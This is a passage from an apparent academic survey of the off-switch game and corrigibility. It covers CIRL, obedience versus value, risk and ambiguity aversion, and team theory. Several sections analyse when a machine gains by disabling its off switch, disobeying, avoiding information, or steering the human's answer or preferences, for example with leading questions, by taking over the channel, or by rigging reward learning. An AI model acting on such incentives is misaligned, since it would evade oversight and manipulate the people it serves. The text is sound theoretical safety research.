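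Adding rounds to the game can also give the machine a reason to disobey. Suppose that the game lasts 100 rounds and the machine has two possible actions. It proposes one, and the human tells it to shut off. The machine learns that this action is worse than doing nothing, but the other might be good, and there are 99 rounds left to propose it. Instead of shutting off, the machine does better to idle for a round and then ask about the second action. Freedman and Gleave restore obedience by giving the human a third answer, "wait". A rational human then orders a shutdown only if no other action is worth taking, so the machine gains nothing by staying on.

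### Obedience and value

A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argued that human mistakes are mostly harmless if the machine has an exact model of how people err, and that serious problems start when that model is wrong. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already examined both situations in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017).

In Milli and colleagues' model, the human orders an action in every round and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features. The human knows the weights and is noisily rational, while the robot has to infer the weights from her orders, a task called inverse reinforcement learning. For most of the analysis the rounds are independent, so the robot gains nothing by experimenting. Milli and colleagues compare this robot with one that follows every order. The autonomy advantage is the extra reward the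 first robot earns, and obedience is the probability that it does what the human ordered.

Their first theorem shows that a robot that chooses the best action by its posterior mean never does worse than one bound to obey, and that its advantage is zero only if it would have followed every order anyway. Because the robot hears the order and can still choose freely, this advantage is the loss from being bound, $V_1 - D$, and the theorem restates the inequality $V_1 \ge D$. They also prove that the best robot always obeys if and only if the human is rational.

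As the human gives repeated orders and the robot learns the weights, its advantage rises towards the maximum and its obedience falls, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. The less rational she is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying her, although it learns more slowly because her orders are noisier evidence. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers cannot have both full obedience and the highest value unless people stop making mistakes.

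All this assumes that the robot's model is right. The paper tests two ways in which it could be wrong:

The robot may think the human is more or less rational than she is. This error does not change its actions if it uses the weights that make her orders most probable. Her choices depend only on the ratio of the weights to $\beta$, so a wrong $\beta$ multiplies every estimated weight by the same number and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. A robot that averages over its posterior can be affected, because a wrong $\beta$ changes how much the evidence counts relative to the prior. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest that averaging, though optimal in theory, may be the worse choice in practice.

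In simulations with ten possible actions per round, a robot whose model of the human's preferences included irrelevant features obeyed more often than it would have with the right model, but still eventually outperformed a robot that followed every order. A robot whose model lacked some of the features the human cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than the fully obedient robot. For example, a robot might assume that coffee gets either steadily better or steadily worse with strength. Medium coffee is not the best choice under any preference it considers, so the robot will never make it, even when ordered to.

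In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) found that errors in the robot's model of rewards can also remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands.

Milli and colleagues use the coffee problem to detect when a robot is missing features. A robot that uses the most probable weights will disagree with a human's first order only if no preferences it can represent would make that order best. So they have the robot obey for the first ten rounds and check, for each order taken alone, whether it would have agreed. If it would often have disagreed, it probably lacks features and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when they were not. The evidence covers only simulated people whose rewards are weighted sums and whose mistakes follow the formula. The check also cannot detect an error that leaves every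 order looking reasonable.

### Exaggerating the machine's uncertainty

If uncertainty makes machines defer, a designer might want to make a machine more uncertain than the evidence supports. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who builds a machine for an unknown customer. Market research gives the designer a prior over $U$, and the customer supplies a noisy signal of her own $U$. The designer can program the machine to treat this signal as noisier than it is, so that the machine stays more uncertain about $U$.

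Making the machine more uncertain strengthens its incentive to defer, but they find that it produces the most value when its uncertainty is exactly what the evidence justifies. The confident machine in the table above shows one way that too much uncertainty loses value. If $\sigma = 5$ is correct, acting at once is worth 10. If a designer makes the machine believe that $\sigma$ is 20, it defers and expects to gain 2.45 by doing so, but it actually loses 2.12 because the human stops too many good actions.

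The loss is larger when the machine has more actions to choose from, even if the human never errs. Suppose that Alice would like exactly one of several hotels, worth 30 to her, and that every other hotel is worth −20. Rob's evidence picks out the right one 90 per cent of the time, however many there are. He proposes it, she stops him if he is wrong, and the result is worth 27 on average. A Rob whose designer has made him disregard the evidence must propose a hotel at random:

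| | Well-informed Rob | Ignorant Rob, 2 hotels | Ignorant Rob, 10 hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice without asking | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Deferring | 27 | 15 | 3 |
| Incentive to defer, $\Delta$ | 2 | 10 | 3 |

The ignorant Robs have a stronger incentive to defer but are worth less to Alice, because her veto protects her from a bad hotel without helping Rob find the good one.

This qualifies the claim that a designer can safely err on the side of doubt. Excessive doubt leads to a few unnecessary questions and mistaken refusals when a machine has one action to propose, but a machine with thousands of possible actions must also know enough to propose a useful one. The extra features that Milli and colleagues recommend add doubt more selectively, since the robot can still learn from orders which features matter. The general point does not depend on a theorem about information, because a policy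 chosen for the wrong beliefs cannot do better than the best policy for the right ones.

### Preferences sent as a message

Benavoli and colleagues object that Wängberg and colleagues model a mistaken human as someone trying to minimise her own utility, and that the machine in that model never learns her preferences. They instead model the off-switch problem as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message that the other uses to choose an action.

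The human's message is a list of choices, such as preferring one amount of butter in a risotto to another. The machine fits a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over utility functions, to these choices. This gives it an estimate of each recipe's utility and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. Given a new recipe, the machine can make it, keep to the best recipe the human already knows, or defer to her. If she never makes mistakes, the result matches Theorem 1. If she does, the machine defers only if its remaining uncertainty after reading the message outweighs her mistakes.

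In the language of decision analysis, the message is a first survey and the final yes or no is a second. A longer message leaves the machine less uncertain, which makes the second survey less valuable. Benavoli and colleagues also give each message a cost proportional to its length. The cost of the first message is the same whatever the machine does next, so it doesn't affect that choice, and the machine defers only if $\Delta$ exceeds the cost of one more answer. If the machine is certain of the human's utility, $\Delta$ is at most 0, so any cost stops it from asking. They conclude that such a machine will always disable its off switch, but they count every decision not to defer as disabling the switch, so their model supports only the claim that the machine will not ask.

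They then simulated 1,000 humans, each of whom sent 30 noisy preferences, and compared four ways for the machine to process them. A machine that kept only its best estimate of the utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. This had to happen, because $\sigma$ is 0 for such a machine and the positive term in Theorem 2 vanishes. Three methods that tracked uncertainty, with varying accuracy, all deferred in some cases and differed little from one another. This result is more useful to an engineer, since it suggests that a rough estimate of uncertainty is enough to produce some deference.

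In another version, the human names both options when their utilities are too close to tell apart, rather than erring at random. Here too, the machine leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. All versions assume that both players know the machine's prior, which Benavoli and colleagues consider unlikely in real applications. They leave open whether designers could use knowledge of human preferences to choose priors that favour deferring.

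## The machine's decision rule, its own updating and its influence on the answer

So far, Rob has always maximised expected utility, trusted his own reasoning and left Alice free to choose her answer. The value-of-information theorem requires a learner to meet all three conditions. Neth doubts that advanced machines would meet the first two. He also notes, without pursuing the point, that Rob's proposal might change what Alice wants.

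### Avoiding risk and ambiguity

Under expected utility, a 10 per cent chance of a gain is worth a tenth of the gain. Many people give more weight than that to the worst that could happen, and designers might want a machine to do the same. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that allows for this, called risk-weighted expected utility. It starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function $r$ of the probability of doing at least that well. If the outcomes have utilities $u_1 \le u_2 \le \dots \le u_n$, the option is worth

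$$u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(\text{at least } u_i)\big)\,(u_i - u_{i-1}).$$

If $r(p) = p$, this is ordinary expected utility with the terms rearranged. If $r(p) = p^2$, a 10 per cent chance of an improvement counts as only 1 per cent, so the worst outcome matters more.

A machine with this second rule will sometimes refuse free information. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, show this with a lottery, and the same numbers work for hotels. Suppose that Rob must book one of two hotels for Alice:

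| Probability | Worth of the first hotel | Worth of the second hotel |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 |
| 89% | 10 | 10 |

The second hotel has an expected utility of 10.9, so a Rob who maximises expected utility books it. With $r(p) = p^2$, the second hotel is worth only 0.99² × 10 + 0.1² × 10 ≈ 9.9, so the risk-avoidant Rob books the first.

Now Alice offers to tell him, for free, whether the two hotels would suit her equally well. If she says yes, his choice makes no difference. If she says no, the second hotel is worth 20 with probability 10/11 and 0 otherwise. He values that at (10/11)² × 20 ≈ 16.5, so he would switch to the second hotel. Listening would therefore give Alice the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, as choosing the second hotel now. He values that at 9.9, less than the 10 he gets by refusing to listen.

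Buchak's *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) traces such refusals to the risk of misleading evidence. Here, there is a 1 per cent chance that Alice's true answer will lead Rob to exchange a hotel worth 10 for one worth 0. For an expected-utility maximiser, the possible gains always make up for this risk, but for a risk-avoidant chooser they may not. Peter Wakker proved in 1988 that every decision theory that violates Savage's sure-thing principle leads to such refusals.

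His proof assumes that choosers predict their later choices and cannot bind themselves. If Rob could commit to booking the first hotel whatever he heard, listening would neither help nor harm him. Giving him a separate goal of forming accurate beliefs might not help. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that an agent pursuing accuracy in the same risk-avoidant way will sometimes do better by its own standard if it avoids evidence.

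A machine may also refuse information if it does not have a single probability for each possibility. Suppose a hotel is equally likely to be worth 30 or −20 to Alice, so booking is worth 5. Rob knows almost nothing about her colleague's tastes, which are independent of hers. He puts the probability that the colleague would like the hotel anywhere between 10 and 90 per cent, and he judges each option by its lowest expected utility across that range. Someone offers to tell him whether Alice and her colleague agree about the hotel. If they agree, the probability that Alice likes it equals the probability that her colleague does, which could be as low as 10 per cent. Booking might then be worth 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 20 = −15, so Rob would do nothing. If they disagree, the range is the same and so is his choice. He therefore prefers not to be told, because booking now is worth 5 and doing nothing is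 worth 0.

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld wrote in 2008 that they knew of only one theory under which a chooser never pays to avoid free data, the standard one with a single prior that meets some technical conditions. Bradley and Steele examined the problem for imprecise probabilities in 2016. Some decision theorists conclude from such results that the alternative theories are irrational. But Neth thinks designers might have good reasons to build machines that attend to the worst case or that don't assume a precise probability when they lack one. A referee suggested that designers could decline to build such machines. Neth replied that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity and may want machines with the same attitudes.

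These refusals have limited bearing on the off-switch game, because the first part of Theorem 1 doesn't need expected utility. Whatever $U$ is, deferring to a reliable Alice turns out at least as well as booking or doing nothing. Any rule that respects dominance, meaning that it never ranks an option below another that cannot turn out better, therefore ranks deferring at least as high as either alternative. The decision rule makes a difference in the refusals described above because what Rob learns there leaves him unsure which option is best.

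Risk avoidance can make a machine more willing to defer. If he maximises expected utility, the confident Rob, who considers every utility from −10 to 90 equally likely, stops deferring when Alice errs more than about 1.2 per cent of the time. If he is risk-avoidant, with $r(p) = p^2$, he continues to defer until she errs almost 2 per cent of the time. At 1.5 per cent, the risk-avoidant Rob values deferring at 23.56 and booking at 23.33, whereas an expected-utility maximiser values them at 39.89 and 40. He gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and Alice's refusals protect him from them. This depends on shutdown being a safe outcome. For a machine that keeps a patient breathing, shutdown might be the worst case, and risk avoidance would then make it less willing to defer.

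### Doubting one's own reasoning

As Skyrms points out, the theorem also requires the learner to be certain that she will update correctly and act on the result. It is not enough that she always does so. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that if she has doubts, it can be rational for her to avoid information.

In one of his examples, Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a coin whose bias she does not know. She can decline to bet, bet 1 at even odds, or make a much riskier bet that pays 2 if she is right and costs her 10 if she is wrong. Without any evidence, she can do no better than decline. After seeing the first toss, she should think it two-thirds likely that the second will land the same way, which makes an even bet on that side worth 1/3. But she gives probability $\varepsilon$ to reading too much into the first toss. She would then be more than 90 per cent sure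 of the same result and would make the riskier bet, which is really worth −2. (Neth sets her confidence at exactly 90 per cent, but at that level the two bets look equally good to her.) Looking at the first toss is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1-\varepsilon) - 2\varepsilon,$$

which is negative if $\varepsilon$ is above 1/7. Ann then maximises expected utility by not looking, even if she would in fact have interpreted the toss correctly.

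Neth proves two general results, assuming that the learner's errors are unrelated to which option is really best. Doubt about the learner's updating never raises the value of information, and any such doubt, however small, makes that value negative for some set of options.

He expects capable machines to have such doubts. Exact updating is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case, and even approximate updating is NP-hard. A machine's updating mechanism is also physical and could break, and an advanced machine would presumably know that.

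Rob's version of the problem is closely related to the problem of misleading answers. Suppose that the confident Rob trusts Alice completely but thinks that, with probability $\varepsilon$, hearing her answer will convince him of its opposite. Listening and then choosing is worth 40.5 − 41$\varepsilon$ to him, the same as deferring is worth when Alice errs with probability $\varepsilon$, so he is again better off not asking if $\varepsilon$ is above about 1.2 per cent. When Rob doubts Alice, he can discount her answer, so listening is never worse than acting, but when he doubts himself, he would have to do the discounting with the reasoning he distrusts.

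Neth's result rules out a general guarantee, but it does not imply that a machine with only slight doubt, as a well-built one might have, will refuse to listen in any particular case. The doubtful Rob, whose range runs from −40 to 60, would keep listening unless he expected to reverse Alice's answers more than 31 per cent of the time. The problem arises mainly when a machine is already nearly sure what to do, and in that case it has little reason to ask even under Theorem 1.

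Another reply is that designers could make the machine certain of its own reasoning. Neth objects that a learner who assigns zero probability to a malfunction and updates correctly can never suspect one, whatever evidence she receives. This would be a serious defect in a machine with an off switch, since one reason to switch it off is that it has malfunctioned.

Neth's discussion implies that a binding switch is a better solution. If Alice's answer takes effect automatically, Rob does not have to interpret it, so his doubts about himself don't affect what happens. Suppose the doubtful Rob faces a reliable Alice but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that he would talk himself out of accepting a no and book anyway. Listening and then choosing is worth 18 − 0.1 × 8 = 17.2 to him, while deferring is worth 18, so he would give up as much as 0.8 to have her answer bind him. The loss from being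 bound, which cannot be negative for a machine that is sure of its reasoning, is −0.8 here. A binding switch protects the machine against its own mistakes but exposes it to Alice's, so the machine should prefer to be bound when it trusts her answers more than its own response to them.

### Information and control

A driller's survey does not change what lies underground, but Rob might be able to influence both what Alice says and what she wants. It helps to analyse the value of knowing something separately from the value of changing it.

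In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define both values using causal influence diagrams. Arrows in these diagrams show which variables affect which, and an arrow from a variable to a decision means that the chooser knows that variable when deciding.

- **Value of information** has its usual meaning, but Everitt and colleagues define it only for variables that the decision does not affect, because otherwise the diagram would contain a loop.
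- A variable has **value of control** if the chooser could do better by determining its value. Decision analysts had this concept by 1986.

Suppose Rob is unsure how much Alice likes the hotel but can change her taste, and his payoff depends on her new taste. He would make her as fond of the hotel as possible and get 60, whereas deferring to her is worth only 18 to him. The theorem does not limit this difference. Alice might not welcome the change, since by her original preferences the hotel could still be worth −40.

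A variable can have value of control even when the agent has no means of influencing it. Everitt and colleagues therefore add the instrumental control incentive, which exists when the agent can use its decision to influence a variable and gains utility through that influence. Their example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The opinions the user held before seeing the posts have value of control, but the system cannot change them. Her later opinions depend on the posts and affect her clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change them. It might, for instance, show posts that provoke strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably.

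To remove this incentive, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the original user would predict. The system would then gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. Similarly, Rob would judge a booking by what Alice wanted before he spoke to her. Their method shows where an incentive could exist but not how strong it would be, and it requires designers to know the causal structure in advance.

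Alice's answer is a different variable from her taste. If she is reliable and Rob's payoff is her original utility, he gains nothing by controlling her answer, because she already gives the best one. If she errs 2 per cent of the time and the switch is binding, the confident Rob has a small incentive to control it, because he gets 40 instead of 39.68 if he phrases his question so that she always says yes. He has then formally deferred, but he has booked without really asking. Controlling what she sees of the hotel could have the same effect. A designer who only checks whether a machine waits for approval would miss both kinds of influence.

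### When steering the answer pays

Steering becomes much more attractive if the machine's objective depends on the answer itself. Suppose that Rob's designers give him 30 for every booking that Alice approves, which is what an approved booking is worth to her on average when the question is neutral. A neutral question gets a yes 60 per cent of the time, so it earns him 18 on average. A leading question that always gets a yes earns him 30, but Alice's average utility falls from 18 to 10 because she gets the hotel whether or not she would like it. If Rob's payoff were Alice's actual utility, he would avoid the leading question, because it would give him no information and lower his average payoff by 8.

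In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) describes how an advanced machine could influence the answer it receives by asking when people are tired, choosing ambiguous words, or taking over the communication channel and supplying the answers itself. He analyses the incentive with a deliberately absurd example based on an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent thinks cake and death are equally likely to be the right thing to value. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right.

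If the agent does not ask, it causes three deaths, which have an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 by its mixed values. If it asks, it does whichever it is told is right, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the information is worth 0.5. But a designer could easily make the agent judge its later actions by its present mixed values. It would then value one cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5, so asking would be worth only 1 on average, and it would not ask.

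Correcting that mistake is not enough. Suppose the agent can already predict that the answer will be "cake", but its design leaves its values evenly split until someone tells it. If it asks, it will value only cake and bake one, for a value of 1. Not asking is still worth 1.5. The agent already knows the answer, but it avoids the question because hearing the answer would change its objective. If it could make three cakes but cause only one death, it would give up some utility to ask.

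Armstrong's remedy begins with a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics. For every action $a$ and every candidate utility function $u$,

$$E\big[P(u \text{ is correct}) \mid a\big] = P(u \text{ is correct}).$$

The agent may learn that $u$ is correct, but its choice of action must not raise the average probability it ends up giving to $u$. Ordinary updating on a fixed fact always satisfies this rule. Suppose Rob is 60 per cent sure that Alice would like the hotel. If he asks a neutral question, there is a 0.6 chance that he will become certain she would like it and a 0.4 chance that he will become certain she would not, so his average probability is still 0.6. If he asks a leading question and treats the guaranteed yes as proof, his average becomes 1, which breaks the rule.

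Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process riggable if an agent's actions can shift the average reward function it learns. In their main example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Banking is easier to succeed at, so it brings a reward of 10, compared with 1 for medicine. Asking the mother reduces the reward by 1.

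| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Value if banking is the right career | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 |
| Value if medicine is the right career | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |
| Career the child then adopts | Banker | Doctor |
| Value by the adopted career | 9 | 1 |

Asking the father is better whichever career is right, but a child who maximises the value of the adopted career asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process leads to this kind of certain loss, either as it stands or after some relabelling of its reward functions, and that a process that is not riggable never does.

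They also trained simulated agents in a small grid. One square held money, worth 10 to a banker, and another held a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each move cost 0.1. An agent that had asked neither parent gave each career half weight. They compared this agent with a "counterfactual" one, whose objective was whatever the mother would say if asked, whether or not it asked her. They treated the mother's answer as correct:

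| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own values | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

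In the first row, the standard agent wastes moves asking a question it can already answer. In the second, it avoids asking. These results come from a twelve-square world in which the researchers gave the agent a faulty learning rule. They show that such a rule produces avoidance and pointless questions, but not how often real training would produce one.

An agent can also manipulate the outcome without changing the average. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess player that is rewarded for winning and assigned white or black by a coin toss. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it gains by losing. The chance that it ends up with a reward for a white win is one half either way, so the process is not riggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward. Armstrong's 2015 paper had found a similar gap and closed it by requiring the conservation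 rule to hold given any fact, such as the coin landing heads. The 2020 paper uses a stronger property than the simple average, calling a process uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change.

The counterfactual agent has an uninfluenceable objective. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with a reward written on paper in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an hour can write its own. If the agent is instead told to maximise the reward that someone would have written had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own, because its message would not tell it what that person would have written.

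Armstrong also proposes extending indifference from shutdown to changes in values. Whenever an agent's utility function changes, its designers add a constant that offsets the expected gain or loss, so that the agent neither seeks nor resists the change. As with indifference to shutdown, the agent then has no reason to maintain the mechanism that updates its values. It will also give up anything it might value later for a tiny gain by its present values.

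Both solutions conflict with part of what people want from an off switch. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process requires designers to decide in advance what counts as evidence about the objective, including what counts as asking someone.

### Evidence about one's own act

Decision theorists knew long before the off-switch game that a learner's acts can interfere with what she learns, as when Costello destroys his match by testing it. Ernest Adams and Roger Rosenkrantz in 1980, and Patrick Maher in 1990, discussed how the value-of-information theorem fails when acts and states are correlated. Armstrong's conservation rule also has a precedent in Bas van Fraassen's 1984 reflection principle, under which someone who knows what probabilities she will have later should adopt them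 now. Armstrong applies the idea to values.

The off switch differs from these cases because Alice's answer is about Rob's own proposal. This self-reference doesn't by itself affect the theorem, since her utility from the hotel is the same whether or not he proposes it, just as the ground holds the same oil whether or not anyone drills. Rob does choose which question she answers, but so did the prenatal testing program, which had every reason to choose the most informative one.

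Rob also decides whether Alice will be able to give him an answer. The driller affects only herself when she declines a survey, but when Rob disables the switch, he loses information and Alice loses control over him. In this model, his only reason to protect her control is the value of that information.

Self-reference is most troublesome when the answer also determines what counts as success. The driller might hire a surveyor who always reports oil, but the report wouldn't change the well's payoff, so she would only be misleading herself. A machine that takes the answer as its objective uses that same answer to judge whether asking was worthwhile, so it can gain by choosing whom to ask.

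Russell's principles avoid this if human preferences are fixed facts and behaviour is only evidence about them. But people's preferences change, partly in response to what machines show them, as in Russell's example of social media. Neth observes that this problem would remain even if machines always let people switch them off. Someone whose preferences a machine has altered may see no reason to press the switch.

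## Games in which human and machine each hold private information

In every version of the off-switch game so far, Alice knows what the hotel is worth to her and Rob knows nothing that she doesn't. She also answers each question without considering what Rob will learn from her answer. In practice, people often act to show a machine what they want, and the machine may know things they don't. The value-of-information theorem covers a single chooser, so it does not settle what two parties should do when they share a payoff but know different things.

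### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the assistance game, in which a human and a machine act together over several rounds. It consists of:

- a set of world states $S$, and a set of actions for each player
- a rule $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ that gives the probability of each next state
- a set $\Theta$ of possible preferences, and a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ that depends on which $\theta$ in $\Theta$ is true
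- a prior $P_0(s_0,\theta)$ over the starting state and the human's preferences, which both players know
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

Chance draws the starting state and $\theta$, and only the human sees $\theta$. In each round, both players see the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward. They do best with the pair of policies that maximises

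$$E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t;\theta)\Big].$$

The game contains no separate reward for teaching or learning. The human has a reason to teach because the machine will use what it learns on her behalf, and the machine has a reason to learn because it shares her reward. The hidden-goal model of Fern and colleagues gives the human no reason to teach because it treats her as part of the machine's environment.

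Cooperative problems are usually very hard to solve when the parties have different information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the assistance game is easier, because the human's knowledge of $\theta$ is the only private information in it. They imagine a coordinator who sees only the information that the players share and gives each of them a rule to follow. The coordinator faces a single-agent problem (a POMDP) whose hidden state is $\theta$ together with the world state. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the machine's probabilities for $\theta$.

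The coordinator must still choose among many rules, since a rule for the human specifies an action for every possible $\theta$. With three actions and ten possible preferences, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ such rules. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove this exponential growth by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. Their method also allows for humans who are not fully rational. In the larger games it could solve, the human taught, the machine interpreted her behaviour as teaching, and she received more reward as a result.

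### Teaching with a second-best choice

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. She first makes two items: two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

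A human who considered only her own turn would always make two of whatever she prefers. Suppose that $\theta$ is 0.49, so that she likes staples very slightly more:

| What she makes | Her own output | What the robot then makes | Its output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The human gives up 0.02 on her turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is her best choice whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92. A human who ignored the robot would make one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5.

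Teaching raises the average total from 69 to 69.27. If the robot could read $\theta$ directly, the average would be 69.28, so she conveys nearly all the useful information by choosing among three options.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a human who steers a robot around a grid to show it which squares are valuable. A human who only tried to collect reward went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the others. A human who chose her path to teach the robot visited both of the grid's valuable areas. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after the second kind of demonstration, even though its learning method assumed the first.

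In the driller's problem, the chance of a given survey result, if there is oil, depends on geology and equipment. The chance that a human makes one of each, if $\theta$ is 0.49, depends on the policy she has adopted, so the meaning of her act depends on whether she is teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states that the machine's change of belief depends on the entire human policy as well as on the action it sees. The optimal pair of policies therefore assumes that each player knows the other's policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it clearly infeasible to program both parties in this way, since one of them is a person.

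### Teams

Team theory had dealt with parties of this kind long before. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed it in the 1950s and published their book on it in 1972. Marschak and Radner's *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2* (1958) is an early version of part of the book. In the basic model, each member $i$ of a team observes something about the state of the world, $\eta_i(s)$, and then makes a decision of her own by a rule $\delta_i$. The team chooses all the rules in advance, so as to maximise

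$$E\big[u\big(s,\ \delta_1(\eta_1(s)),\ \dots,\ \delta_N(\eta_N(s))\big)\big].$$

Each team member's best decision rule depends on the rules the others use. For example, a salesman who must accept or refuse an order without knowing what the factory has promised elsewhere needs to know how the factory manager decides.

The off-switch game is a team problem with two members. The human answers only if the machine waits, but she can decide in advance what she would answer, so the order of moves does not affect the best joint policy. In the original game, the human knows $U$ and the machine knows only the prior.

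### The partially observable off-switch game

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give both players private information. Chance draws a state $s$, and each player receives an observation that depends on it. The players then have the same moves as in the original game, and both receive $u_a(s)$ if the action happens and $u_o(s)$ if it does not. The game has a single round, asking carries no penalty, the human is rational, and both players know the rules and probabilities. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies with the highest expected payoff.

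In their File Deletion Game, a human wants the machine to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only she knows which. The machine obtains code for the job, which works on only one of the versions, and only the machine can tell which one. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
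|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes version 1.0, while legacy code merely fails on version 2.0. If the machine always waits, the human learns nothing about the code. She stops it on version 1.0, where it is worth −1 to her on average, and allows it on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The human and the machine do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code, which the human again allows on version 2.0 and stops on version 1.0. Their expected payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well. Under the best policies, then, the machine sometimes bypasses a human who is perfectly rational and shares its payoff.

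When the machine has legacy code, running it is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Waiting is worth −0.5, because she allows the code only on version 2.0, where it fails. The incentive to defer is therefore −1.5, even though her answer is informative, since a no means version 1.0, where legacy code works. A machine that could hear her answer and then choose would run the code after a no and drop it after a yes, which is worth 1.5. The incentive to defer is the value of this information, 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, minus the loss from being bound by her answer, 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.

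Earlier, a machine had reason to do the opposite of what Alice said only when she was wrong most of the time. Here the human makes no mistakes, but she cannot see the code and applies a rule to it that suits modern code.

The problem disappears if the machine can attach a note marked "legacy". It can then wait every time and she always decides correctly, so the payoff rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. With legacy code, the note raises the payoff from 1 to 1.5. If the effort it takes her to read and understand the note outweighs that gain of 0.5, they do better without it, and the machine should run legacy code without asking.

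### When one party knows everything the other knows

Garber and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies has the machine always wait if the human's observation contains everything useful in the machine's, and that some optimal pair has it never wait if the reverse holds. In either case, the better-informed party can make the whole decision, even without knowing the full state.

When the human sees everything the machine sees, the proof compares the original game with one in which the machine also receives the human's observation. In the second game, the human can work out what the machine would do and reproduce any joint policy by herself, so it is optimal for the machine always to wait. The machine has at least as much information in this game as in the original, so its best payoff is at least as high. But a machine that always waits ignores what it sees, so the same policy earns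 the same payoff in the original game and must be optimal there too.

The first part of Theorem 1 is a special case, since the machine in the original off-switch game observes nothing that the human does not. The File Deletion Game falls between the two extremes because each party knows something the other does not.

Full communication leads to the same extremes. If the machine can report everything it observes, the human becomes the better informed party and the machine can always wait. If the human can report everything she observes, including what she wants, the machine never needs to wait.

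### Information cannot lower the best joint payoff

If one member of a team receives a better observation, she can still follow her old rule, so the highest payoff the team can reach does not fall. This extends the value-of-information theorem to teams with a common payoff, but the result depends on the members choosing their rules jointly. Kamien and others showed in 1990 that in games with competing interests, information that everyone receives can leave every player worse off.

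Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, work out when one arrangement of information is better than another for parties who share a payoff. Blackwell's test for one chooser was whether adding noise to the better survey could turn it into the other. With two parties, each may add noise to her own observation, and they may coordinate the noise using a shared random signal, such as a public coin toss, as long as the noise doesn't carry one party's information to the other.

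An example that Garber and colleagues adapt from this work shows why. Two coins land heads or tails, and acting is worth 2 if they differ and −1 if they match. If the human sees one coin and the machine sees the other, they can get at most 3/4 on average. If the machine sees nothing and the human learns only whether the coins differ, they can get 1. The second arrangement contains less information in total, since anyone who saw both coins could work out whether they differ, but it gives a better result because the human alone knows whether acting is worthwhile.

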